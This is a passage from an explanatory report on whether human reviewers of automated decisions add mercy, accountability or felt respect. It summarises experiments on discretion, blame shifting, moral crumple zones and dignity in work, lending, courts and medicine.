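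*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) makes a similar guess, that people trust a doctor or manager to respond to an appeal to emotion but see auditors as impersonal. It did not measure this belief. It asked people what should happen when several equally good models disagree about the same person. Letting a human decide was more popular in high-stakes settings where people usually know the decision-maker, such as medicine and employment. For a tax audit, which is also high-stakes, people leaned towards a random choice. If the guess is right, people would expect much less sympathy from a reviewer they will never meet.

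### Paying for a human who can change the rule

Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) tested the preference for human discretion with real money in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*. In January 2020 they recruited 90 students, 60 as "workers" and 30 as "deciders". The workers were paired, and each earned 10 cents for every on-screen slider they moved to the exact middle in eight minutes. The computer then doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair and pooled the pair's money. The pair's shares depended on a rule, such as equal shares or payment by merit, which the computer had drawn from the deciders' proposals.

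Before starting work, and without knowing the rule, each worker could pay 10 cents to choose whether a computer or a human would apply it. The computer had to follow the rule, while the human would see what both workers had earned and could then switch to a different rule at no cost. Workers could also keep their money and not choose. Most of those who paid chose the human.

That could mean people like having a human there, or that they like someone who can depart from the rule. A second experiment, in February and March 2020, separated the two. The preference for a human disappeared when the human could still change the rule but would lose the whole €10 payment for doing so.

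| The human option | Workers | Chose the human | Chose the computer | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could change the rule freely | 60 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Would lose €10 by changing the rule | 58 | 14% | 19% | 67% |

These workers valued a human over a computer only when the human was free to make exceptions to the rule. The samples were small, and the students came from a technical university, where people may be unusually comfortable with software. The experiments never offered a computer that could change the rule, so it is unclear whether the workers would have valued that freedom in software too.

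Jauernig and colleagues think some workers hoped for mercy. In the first experiment, workers who ended up with a human decider averaged 19 correct sliders, compared with 28 for those who ended up with the computer. Poor performers may have expected a human to take pity on them and share the money more equally. But workers made their choice before the task, so some may have tried less hard because they expected leniency. Among workers who actively chose, those who picked the human averaged about 20 sliders and those who picked the computer about 27, a difference that was not statistically significant.

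Only four of the 20 deciders who could change the rule freely did so, and only one of the 15 who had to pay to change it. All five switched to the rule they had proposed at the start, before they knew anything about the workers. They seem to have acted on their own idea of fairness, and there is little sign that any of them took pity on a particular worker.

The workers may want discretion only on moral questions. Chicago Booth's *What Would Make Americans Eat Better?* describes research by Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels, who found that most people expect algorithms to maximise a particular outcome. Many people accept this when an app chooses a driving route, but object when a decision could harm someone or limit their rights. People may doubt that software can balance a benefit office's aims of paying claims accurately and avoiding cruelty.

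### Expecting discretion without wanting it

People can believe that human reviewers have more discretion than algorithms and still not prefer a human. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with 170 people. Each participant privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One participant, chosen at random, would win €15 times the number they reported, so participants could gain by lying. An experimenter or an algorithm would then decide whether to check the winner's card and whether to cut the prize if the report was false.

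Some participants knew the exact procedure, in which the checker only drew lots and so could not be lenient. Others read only that the experimenter or the algorithm would decide. Afterwards, 162 of the 170 said a human had more discretion than a machine, and 150 said a human made more errors. But 88 said they would rather have a human check their report, and 82 a machine.

Among people who did not know the procedure, liars who faced a human overstated their number by about 3.1 on average, compared with 3.7 for liars who faced an algorithm. If hoping for leniency made people lie more, the first group should have told the biggest lies. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that lying to a person seems more shameful and lying to a machine more like gambling. The two groups had only 17 and 22 liars, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

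Whether participants thought their checker had more discretion did not predict how much they lied. This is weak evidence that the belief has no effect, because only eight people disagreed with it, too few for a good comparison.

### The power to spare and the power to favour

A reviewer who is allowed to excuse a late form from a sick stranger might also excuse one from her cousin. She can favour people without noticing it, as study participants may have done when they used a risk score differently for Black and white defendants. Her mercy can also leave someone else worse off. A bank that approves one more credit card takes nothing from its other customers, but a housing office that excuses a family's missed deadline may give them a home that would have gone to the next family on the waiting list.

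Lyons and colleagues' 2021 analysis of responses to Australia's consultation on AI ethics found that only a few mentioned the bias, delay and extra cost that human reviewers could bring. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022) reports that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, because they are less likely to think that prejudice motivated it. A reviewer who is more lenient with some groups than others may therefore anger the public more than software that produces the same pattern.

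Defenders of discretion reply that a rule without exceptions is also unjust. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that lawmakers must write in general terms and cannot foresee every case, so a judge should sometimes decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known the facts.

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Tamil Nadu in southern India. To get a card for widows' benefits, a woman had to provide her husband's death certificate. One woman's husband had disappeared, and nobody knew whether he was dead. The collector, the district's most senior official, repeatedly refused her and several others in similar circumstances. When the women went together to demand the cards and the media took notice, the collector provided them right away.

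Software that required a death certificate would have refused these women every time. But a human official with the power to make an exception also refused them until they protested. The state could make this exception a rule by accepting proof that a husband has been missing for some years, and software could then apply that rule to women who never joined a protest. Karusala and colleagues leave open whether such exceptions become policy, but recommend that agencies tell other applicants when they make one.

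The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy raised a harder problem for mercy in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. A judge who gives a lighter sentence because something about the offender makes it right is only being just, while a judge who does so without such a reason is unfair to the people she punishes for the same offence. Murphy accepted that a private creditor can show mercy, because the debt is hers to forgive. On this view a bank may be generous with its own money, but a benefits official needs a reason that would apply equally to any other claimant in the same position.

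People who want mercy may not accept this. They may think that a decent official sometimes lets someone off without being able to state a rule, and that a system where this never happens is cold. They then have to accept that some people in the same position will not be let off.

### Whom judges spare

Judges respond to things that a strict reading of the law leaves out. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, even when Posner and Saran prompted it to act more like a human judge. The comparison includes only 31 judges, and GPT-4o is an old model, so later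 ones may behave differently. Law students also followed precedent, so a reviewer with legal training but little experience may be harder to move than a judge.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia were consistently lenient with young defendants. In the early 2000s, the state began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, hoping to keep those least likely to reoffend out of prison. The scores influenced sentences, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because of this leniency, since young defendants are more likely than older ones to reoffend. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they see them as less to blame.

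These decisions would count as mistakes if reoffending were the only measure, but the judges had another aim. Their leniency follows a general principle about age, though, so Virginia could have written it into the sentencing rules, and software could have applied it.

Albright found a pattern in Kentucky that is harder to defend, because a defendant's chance of leniency depended on race and on where the case came up. The state's system recommended release without money bail for people with low or moderate scores, and judges could override it. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the recommendation more often, which partly explains why the recommendation widened the racial gap among people with identical scores. Even the same judge was more likely to override it for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a similar white one.

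Judges' leniency can also depend on how serious the charge is. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. The study's measure was later crime, though many people would probably agree that someone facing a petty charge should not wait in jail. By that measure, a model trained only to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Their departures from their usual practice, whether out of pity, irritation or because of a good argument, seem to have done more harm than good on average.

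In another study in the review, from 2025, human judges were both more lenient and more accurate than a risk tool. The judges could release a defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash payment. Compared with their decisions, the tool's recommendations wrongly treated more people as likely to reoffend and were needlessly harsh in requiring cash.

### What it takes to persuade an official

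Applicants have to reach an official before they can try to persuade one. Karusala and colleagues studied how people do so when applying for land deeds around Chennai, India, and for housing assistance around Boston in the United States. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions. In 2023 the researchers interviewed 44 people, including applicants, officials, lawyers and charity workers. They recruited many of the applicants through organisations that help them, so the interviews are weaker evidence about people without such help.

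An official's power to make exceptions does not help people the official would rather not hear from. The Indian applicants were from the Irula, an Indigenous community. Officials often asked for bribes just to acknowledge an application, and some claimed they had never received it. Residents of one village said a local leader had put them lower on the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. The legal advocate for a local charity said many leaders from dominant castes did not want Irula families to have permanent homes because the leaders needed their labour.

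The charity's coordinators, who were Irula themselves, therefore did much of the persuading. They kept a copy of every application and asked officials to sign and date it at each follow-up visit. On Mondays, they could hand a petition to the collector, who would pass it down to a lower official in front of everyone. When this failed, the charity's lawyer could threaten to go to court, which once got a village its water connection right away. Some women told the researchers that, unlike educated people, "we can't speak well or courageously".

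Applicants to Boston's housing authorities could formally appeal to a hearing officer, but they still needed to know what kind of argument would work. One lawyer explained that a tenant about to lose her housing might say that she is sorry and it won't happen again. He would tell the officer that she was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that her doctor would review her medication to prevent another incident. The tenant is asking for mercy, while the lawyer is giving the officer a reason that the rules already recognise. He also coached clients to avoid outbursts and answer briefly, because hearing officers like condensed facts.

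A hearing officer said she decided on legal grounds, not on how people came across. Even if she does, a strictly legal hearing favours people who know which facts matter in law. A case manager worried about clients with cognitive impairments, who sometimes answered "no" when they meant "yes", even after practice.

Some people don't want to persuade anyone. One mother who had come to the United States from El Salvador won her appeal with a case manager's help, but said she still did not understand the original refusal and would not appeal again because she did not want to bother anybody. *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the project from the Harvard research centre CRCS, lists fear and a lack of legal knowledge among the things that stop people from contesting a decision even when they have an explanation for it. In these interviews, the people who most needed leniency from an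 official were often poorly placed to ask for it.

Officials sometimes made allowances without anyone asking. Applicants in Boston generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority. One employee waited a few extra days before sending a refusal to someone in a homeless shelter, because people there did not check their post regularly. She also added a translation from Google Translate to letters for applicants she had met and knew did not speak English, but applicants she had never met got the letter in English only.

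## Does a reviewer give people someone to hold to account?

An applicant who fails to persuade an official may still expect her to answer for the decision. Suppose a benefits office stops a man's payments because its software has confused him with someone of the same name. He may want an explanation, someone to blame, or someone with a duty to correct the mistake. People call all three accountability, but a reviewer might provide one without the others. A clerk could explain the mix-up but have no power to pay him. The office could repay him without saying why the payments stopped. If it only disciplined the clerk, he would get neither his money nor an explanation.

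### Explanation, blame and compensation

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments for *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, each with about 200 Americans recruited online. Every participant read eight short descriptions of real defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the bail advice or decision in each case. In the first experiment, a judge followed advice from either an AI program or another judge, and participants rated the adviser. In the second, the AI program or a judge decided alone, and participants rated the decision-maker. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated separately how far they agreed that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its actions, deserved blame for any harm, and should compensate those harmed. They also gave ratings for five other meanings of responsibility.

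Participants agreed most strongly that advisers and decision-makers should justify themselves, and least strongly that they should be blamed or should provide compensation. Ratings of blame and compensation tended to rise and fall together, while ratings of justification followed a different pattern, so a person can want an explanation without strongly wanting to blame anyone.

They also asked nearly as much of the AI as of the humans. They thought human advisers had a slightly greater duty than AI advisers to justify their advice, by 0.17 points, but their ratings of human and AI decision-makers did not differ significantly. They blamed humans and AI to a similar degree and were about equally willing to say that either should pay compensation, although a program has no money. They rated humans clearly higher only on such things as having the authority and skill for the task.

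Support for compensation may have been weak because the experiments used bail decisions. Lima and colleagues note that at least 21 US states paid nothing to people they had wrongly convicted, and participants may have thought that the court or the government should pay. The experiments did not ask about the court, the government, or the judge who followed the AI's advice, who was the closest equivalent to a reviewer.

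### Who gets the blame when a person follows software

Legal scholars and ethicists have worried that officials will agree with software so that they can blame it for mistakes. Albright suggested that Kentucky judges followed lenient recommendations partly because they expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation if a defendant reoffended. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would in fact blame a judge less in such cases.

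In the first experiment, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that the judge had received a recommendation from an algorithm, and had either followed its recommendation of probation or rejected its recommendation of prison. In other versions, a probation officer gave the advice, alone or alongside the algorithm.

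Participants blamed the judge who followed the algorithm slightly more than the judge who decided alone, by 9% of the length of the scale. They also blamed the judge who rejected its advice more than the one who decided alone, by 6% of the scale. They blamed the algorithm for its bad recommendation, but did not blame the judge any less as a result. In a second experiment, with 1,423 people in March 2022, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant, so the algorithm again gave the judge no detectable protection from blame.

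Some participants seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected her duty. One explained blaming judges by saying "they hold the office". In a mediation analysis of the second experiment, the belief that the judge should have relied more on her own judgement accounted for about 66% of the extra blame for following the algorithm. This is weak evidence, because the extra blame was not statistically significant and Ozer and colleagues warn that the mediation result is not very robust.

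The person harmed in this story was a pedestrian, not the defendant. Ozer and colleagues could not test the opposite mistake, jailing someone who would not have reoffended, because nobody can know what a jailed defendant would have done if released. People may be harsher on a judge who frees a dangerous driver than on an official who approves a wrongful refusal. The experiments also had no version in which the algorithm decided alone, so they can show how an algorithm's advice changes the blame a judge receives, but not what difference it makes to add a judge to an automated decision.

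A study of bank loans is closer to a refused applicant's situation. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told participants that a two-member lending team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member was at fault. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI. Across four studies with about 1,800 participants, people rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI. In the study with the largest gap, the employee scored 65.6 with an AI and 51.4 with a colleague.

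The gap appeared even when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually try to deflect blame from themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to a belief that AI has little autonomy. People who think the software can only follow its instructions infer that the employee must have been the one with a choice. Nothing in the stories supported this inference, so people may apply it just as readily to a reviewer who had no real power. The researchers did not preregister the four studies, but the effect appeared in all of them.

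Other research has found that people do shift blame to machines. *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,653 people in Germany, who tended to assign moral responsibility to an AI system that advised a physician. In the third of three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people who blamed one party more blamed the other less, whether the parties were humans or machines. Evidence also conflicts on driving shared between a human and an automated system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

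These results might be compatible if people blame software that seems to act by itself but still blame a person who seems to be in charge of it. The judge held an official position and had the final say, while Meier and colleagues studied machines that people saw as acting autonomously. If so, an organisation that announces that a person reviews its decisions gives people someone to blame, whether or not the reviewer could have prevented the mistake.

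### Would people challenge a decision with no person behind it?

If people felt that only a human could answer for a decision, they might not bother to challenge one made by software. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this in a survey experiment with 5,000 Americans, published by the research organisation RAND as *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*. Each person read two stories. In one, a company rejected a well-qualified job applicant. In the other, a state agency wrongly suspected an unemployed person of fraud and refused them benefits they were entitled to. The researchers randomly varied whether humans or an AI algorithm made the decision in each story.

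Respondents then imagined being the person in the story and said how likely they would be to take various actions. The table covers those who thought the process unfair and shows the share who were somewhat or very likely to take each action.

| Story and decision-maker | Do nothing | Complain or appeal | Sue alone | Join a class action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, AI | 56.5% | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% |
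| Job, humans | 56.7% | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Benefits, AI | 23.8% | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% |
| Benefits, humans | 32.6% | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% |

People were at least as willing to challenge the algorithm as the humans. They were significantly more willing to join a class action against the algorithm's decision in both stories, and to complain or appeal in the benefits story. Willingness to sue individually did not differ significantly.

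The table understates how many more people would challenge an algorithm's decision than a human's, because it leaves out everyone who thought the process was fair. In the benefits story, 70% of those who read about the algorithm thought the process was unfair, compared with 41.5% of those who read about officials. So about 61% of everyone who read about the algorithm both thought the process was unfair and expected to complain, compared with 33% of those who read about officials. In the job story, the figures are about 32% and 11%.

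These people evidently did not think that software left them with nobody to complain about. Both stories mentioned an organisation that used the algorithm, and the survey did not ask whom respondents would hold responsible. No version of the survey included a reviewer, so it cannot show whether adding one would bring more complaints or fewer. Its respondents were only imagining a complaint, and the interviews in Boston suggest that real applicants may be more reluctant. Treyger and colleagues add that people who are willing to complain also need a legal right to challenge the decision, and judges and juries who are ready to find fault when software made it.

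### Does expected accountability make a decision seem more legitimate?

Very few studies test this directly. The blame experiments measured whom people held responsible, not whether they accepted the decision. The legitimacy experiments varied whether a person took part and what that person did, but generally did not tell participants whether the person would have to answer for a mistake. German respondents who preferred an employee to make the final decision may have expected the employee to answer for it, or may have valued the employee's judgement.

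Respondents to the RAND survey thought the algorithm was much less fair than the humans, but they were no less ready to challenge it. A feeling that they had no recourse therefore probably doesn't explain why they thought it less fair. They were more concerned about mistakes and secrecy. In the benefits story, 60% of those who read about the algorithm thought the process was not transparent, compared with 46% of those who read about the officials. This suggests that being able to get an explanation may matter for legitimacy, though Treyger and colleagues did not test whether better explanations would close the gap.

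In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, participants thought a refusal was fairer when they could object to it, even if the objection went back to the same software. This suggests that they valued a way to get the decision changed, and that having a person answer for it added little. Neither study found evidence that people accept a decision more readily because there is someone to blame.

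A proper test would tell all participants that a named officer had reviewed a refusal, then randomly vary whether she had to give reasons, whether her employer would discipline her for mistakes, and whether she could order compensation. If participants considered the refusal more legitimate only when she could be disciplined, people would be looking for someone to blame. If they did so only when she had to give reasons or could order compensation, they could get what they wanted from an organisation that explained its decisions and corrected mistakes without naming an officer.

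### Blaming the nearest person

A reviewer who attracts blame may draw it away from those who caused the problem. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such a person to a car's crumple zone, except that the car's protects the driver, while a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. The idea builds on the liability sponge by explaining how the operator comes to be blamed. People and news outlets look first at whoever was at the controls, and rarely at those who designed the controls or decided how to run the system.

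One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, but it was draining away. They had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the control room, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Plant managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks but chose not to shut the reactor down. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error.

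The same thing happened after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver at first received nearly all the blame, though she may well have deserved some of it. A video showed her looking down before the crash, and within days the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against her. Two months later, a preliminary report by federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time.

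Elish does not claim that people always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time they reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technician had had no way to see that anything was wrong. Elish concludes that people are most likely to blame the operator straight after a highly publicised accident.

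Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. Unlike a disaster, a single wrongful refusal seldom makes the news, and there may be no inquiry that eventually looks beyond the clerk. But the claimant has the same difficulty as newspaper readers did in 1979. He may know the name on his letter but not who bought the software, set its threshold or decided how many files the clerk must clear in a day.

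### How responsible overseers feel

Organisations may hope that a reviewer who expects to answer for mistakes will be more careful. This depends on how responsible she feels, which may not match how much others blame her. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't blame me*, where 274 people each oversaw a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, for example in bad weather. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six possible actions or reject them all.

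An AI system blocked some actions because it classified them as unsafe. Participants could choose from six, four, two or one action, depending on their group. The correct action remained available in the first nine situations. In the last, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with four or six. The groups did not differ significantly in how much responsibility they gave the AI's developer, even though those with one action took less themselves.

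The restriction improved decisions only when it left overseers a single action. In this experiment, the design that prevented most crashes also made overseers feel least responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer in such a system if the restrictions undermine her responsibility and she adds little.

A credit officer whose screen offers only a button to confirm is in a similar position to the participants who were offered one action. They could reject everything, but people in all groups rarely did, since doing nothing could not save the drone. A bank might add a second button to make the officer feel more responsible without giving her the information or time to use it. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, but their experiment could not test them because the AI only removed bad options. The participants were also not professional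 overseers and nobody could be hurt, so real reviewers may feel responsible for longer, or learn to stop caring sooner.

### Does a named official keep the organisation answerable?

Defenders of human review can accept all this and still want a named official, so that the organisation can't blame the computer, a refused claimant has someone to write to, and a court has someone to question. An official who changes one decision in a thousand could do this as well as one who changes a hundred. Aviation already works this way. US rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though the autopilot does most of the flying, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this.

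People seem to hold officials responsible even if they rarely step in. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 260 people read about an AI system that misjudged how urgently a hospital patient needed care, and the patient died. In different versions, a nurse had to authorise each decision, stepped in only when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. People held her about equally responsible in the first two versions and much less responsible in the third.

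The nurse's presence did not stop people from blaming the hospital. In a second experiment, with 520 people, the system either met or failed two conditions. It had to respond to the reasons that staff would consider decisive, and someone who understood it had to be answerable for how it behaved. When it failed these conditions, people held the hospital's board and IT staff more responsible. The effect was small, accounting for 2% to 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. But people held the nurse just as responsible even when the system she had to work with was badly designed. The defenders are right that the organisation can still be blamed, but so can the official, regardless of what she could have done.

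The argument is weaker when the claimant wants an explanation, which mattered most to the participants in Lima and colleagues' experiments. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) separates role responsibility, the duties for which someone must answer to others, from causal responsibility, how much that person influenced the result. An official who signs thousands of automated refusals has a great deal of role responsibility but almost no causal responsibility. She can tell a claimant why the software refused him only if it keeps a usable record of the reasons, and the office could then use that record to tell him without her.

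Organisations can also be legally responsible for software that no official supervised, as the Hamburg fine and Michigan's class action settlement show. But a fine does not necessarily help the people who were refused, and a lawsuit can take years. An official with the power to reopen a file could have helped them much sooner.

Having that power matters more than being named as responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, advises organisations to check whether a person has the authority to stop an action, the relevant information, the tools to change it and enough time. If not, one remedy is to move the responsibility to someone who already has these. In a benefits office, that would often be the manager who chose the software and can change its settings, not the clerk who signs the letters. This manager might never look at an individual claim unless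 someone complained, but could demand an explanation from the supplier, reopen every similar refusal and pay what the office owed. The holiday hosts wanted something like this when they said that City Hall, not its contractor, should answer to citizens. An office could appoint such a manager without having anyone review each decision.

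## Does a reviewer make people feel respected?

A benefits office could explain its refusals and correct its mistakes without having anyone review each claim, and some claimants would still object. They believe it is demeaning to be judged by a machine, even correctly. Suppose the office's software refuses a man whose income is just over the limit and who has no special circumstances to plead, as any careful official would have done. If he still feels insulted, his complaint is that nobody thought him worth a person's attention.

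In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases in which software had made a decision against someone, such as refusing a loan or a promotion. One participant said of one case that the software was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignoring the man's ability and success. Later studies of dignity often quote this one participant's phrase. Others found the decisions impersonal or missed any "sense of negotiation", and one called the software "rude". But another participant said that you can't really judge a computer that just does what it's told.

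The person who complained about the percentage felt insulted, but also thought the software had left out relevant facts, as many of Lee's participants did. The interviews can't separate the insult from the worry about accuracy. They also included no human decision-makers, so they don't show whether people would have felt any better about a refusal from a bank manager.

### Dignity at work and in hospital

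Two later experiments made that comparison. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) asked 446 North American workers to imagine that either their manager or an AI algorithm had made a decision about them, such as on hiring, training, a bonus or dismissal. Both decision-makers used the same data, and neither spoke to the employee. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how far the decision-maker had treated them with respect and dignity, and how far it had dehumanised them, for example by treating them "as if I were an object".

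In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) used the same scales with 478 people who imagined being patients. In some stories, a health professional or an AI app decided whether they had an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. In others, the professional or app decided whether they would get a kidney or a ventilator that other patients also needed.

| Decision | Respect, human | Respect, AI | Dehumanised, human | Dehumanised, AI |
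|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, good news | 3.88 | 3.29 | 2.53 | 3.42 |
| Work, bad news | 3.06 | 2.92 | 3.05 | 3.62 |
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis made | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

Participants felt more dehumanised by the AI than by the human in every row. The differences in felt respect were smaller, and they were not statistically significant for bad news at work or for either outcome with the kidney or ventilator. Formosa and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker matters more for respect in a diagnosis, while the outcome matters more when a hospital allocates something scarce.

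The best evidence that people find a machine's judgement demeaning in itself comes from comparing workers whom the AI favoured with workers whom the manager turned down. Those the AI favoured felt more respected (3.29 against 3.06), but they also felt more like objects (3.42 against 3.05), even though they got the decision they wanted.

People who agree that software treats them as objects may just be describing what software does, though, rather than feeling insulted. In the workplace study, about 13% of the coded remarks about the AI were that it could be neither respectful nor disrespectful, or neither fair nor unfair, compared with 2% to 3% of those about managers. Binns and colleagues had dropped questions about respectful treatment from their study, partly because these seemed too specific to humans to ask about a computer.

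Human decision-makers did not always make people feel respected either. One participant felt "treated as a number in an equation" after a health professional refused them a ventilator or kidney. When people received bad news at work, 6.3% of their remarks about managers were complaints about a missing explanation, compared with 2.5% of their remarks about the AI. People may expect a person to explain a decision, so a reviewer who gives no explanation could disappoint them more than software would.

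Both experiments compared a human who decides alone with software that decides alone, and neither included a reviewer. They therefore show the most that a reviewer could add if people saw her as the real decision-maker.

### Good news from a person

In the workplace study, the human advantage in felt respect was 0.59 points for good news and only 0.14 for bad news. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in ten studies of how customers react to company decisions, such as those on loan or membership applications. Customers thought better of the company when a person accepted them than when an algorithm did. They were about equally unhappy with a rejection from either, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*. Managers had instead expected algorithms to cause the most trouble when rejecting people.

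Yalcin and colleagues attribute this to how people explain good and bad news to themselves. An applicant accepted by a person can easily think she deserved it, while acceptance by an algorithm makes her feel like one number among many. A rejected applicant wants to blame someone or something else, and can blame an algorithm as easily as a person. This fits Lind and Tyler's idea that people look for signs of their standing in a group. Software isn't a member of the group, so being accepted by it is a weak sign that the group values them.

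The medical results fit less well. The human advantage in felt respect was slightly larger when the patient got no diagnosis, or no kidney or ventilator, than when they did. But a skin cancer diagnosis is bad news, and Formosa and colleagues counted it as the positive outcome only because it explained the patient's symptoms.

If the pattern among customers holds more widely, many organisations put their reviewers where people notice them least. A bank that approves loans automatically and sends only the refusals to a credit officer has a good reason to do so, because the review protects applicants from mistakes. But it probably won't make refused applicants feel much more respected.

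One of the ten studies also suggests that the warm feeling does not depend on a person's attention. Participants applied to a country club, which accepted all of them. They felt better about the club when a person called Sam had handled the application than when an algorithm had. But they felt about as good when the algorithm had a cartoon face and the name Sam.

### Does a doctor's review restore the doctor's ratings?

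The warmth that people feel towards a human decision-maker might carry over to software that a human checks. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested this with 2,280 people in two experiments, the second with a sample representative of the UK population. Participants read four online exchanges in which a patient asked a question about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and received an answer. Everyone read the same answers, but some believed that a doctor had written them, some that an AI had, and some that a doctor had worked with an AI.

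Participants rated answers labeled "doctor plus AI" as less empathic and less reliable than answers labeled as the doctor's alone, and no better than those labeled as the AI's. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow the advice if they were told an AI had taken part, even when they read that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented its answers. All three groups found the answers equally easy to understand.

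The differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the doctor group would give a higher empathy rating than one from the joint group only about 57% of the time. The participants were also judging a single reply to someone else. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a 2026 survey experiment, found that people considered advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse than to an AI, but that whether the advice fitted what they already expected mattered more.

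Using AI can also lower people's opinion of a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a doctor's empathy at 4.00 on average when the description did not mention AI. The rating fell to 3.80 if the doctor used AI for administrative work, even though this might leave more time for patients, and to 3.72 if the doctor used it to plan treatment. People were less willing to make an appointment in both cases.

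These results conflict with the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which people's reluctance to use medical AI disappeared when it only supported a human's decision. Reis and colleagues suggest that the description of the doctor's role may be crucial, and point to a study in which people trusted a human and an AI together more once they were assured that humans would still make the decisions. Yalcin and colleagues found something similar for company decisions. Applicants accepted by an algorithm reacted less warmly than those accepted by a person, even when they were told that a person monitored the process (Rotterdam School of Management, 2022). People seem to give a human little credit for monitoring a decision unless that person also makes it.

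### Presence, reasons or a hearing

A reviewer could convey respect by being there, by giving reasons or by listening. Henning and Langenbach's experiment on reasons, with 4,250 people in Germany, helps separate the first two. Participants read refusal letters from public authorities to an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student who had applied for a master's degree. In the letters from a human decision-maker, the only sign of a human was a signature. The automated letters had none and stated that the decision was fully automated.

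Participants rated on seven-point scales how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, which is close to asking about respect. The two answers were so similar that the researchers averaged them. When the letters gave no reasons, the signed letter scored 0.58 points higher on this average than the automated one, but participants probably took the signature to mean that an official had made the decision, not just reviewed it.

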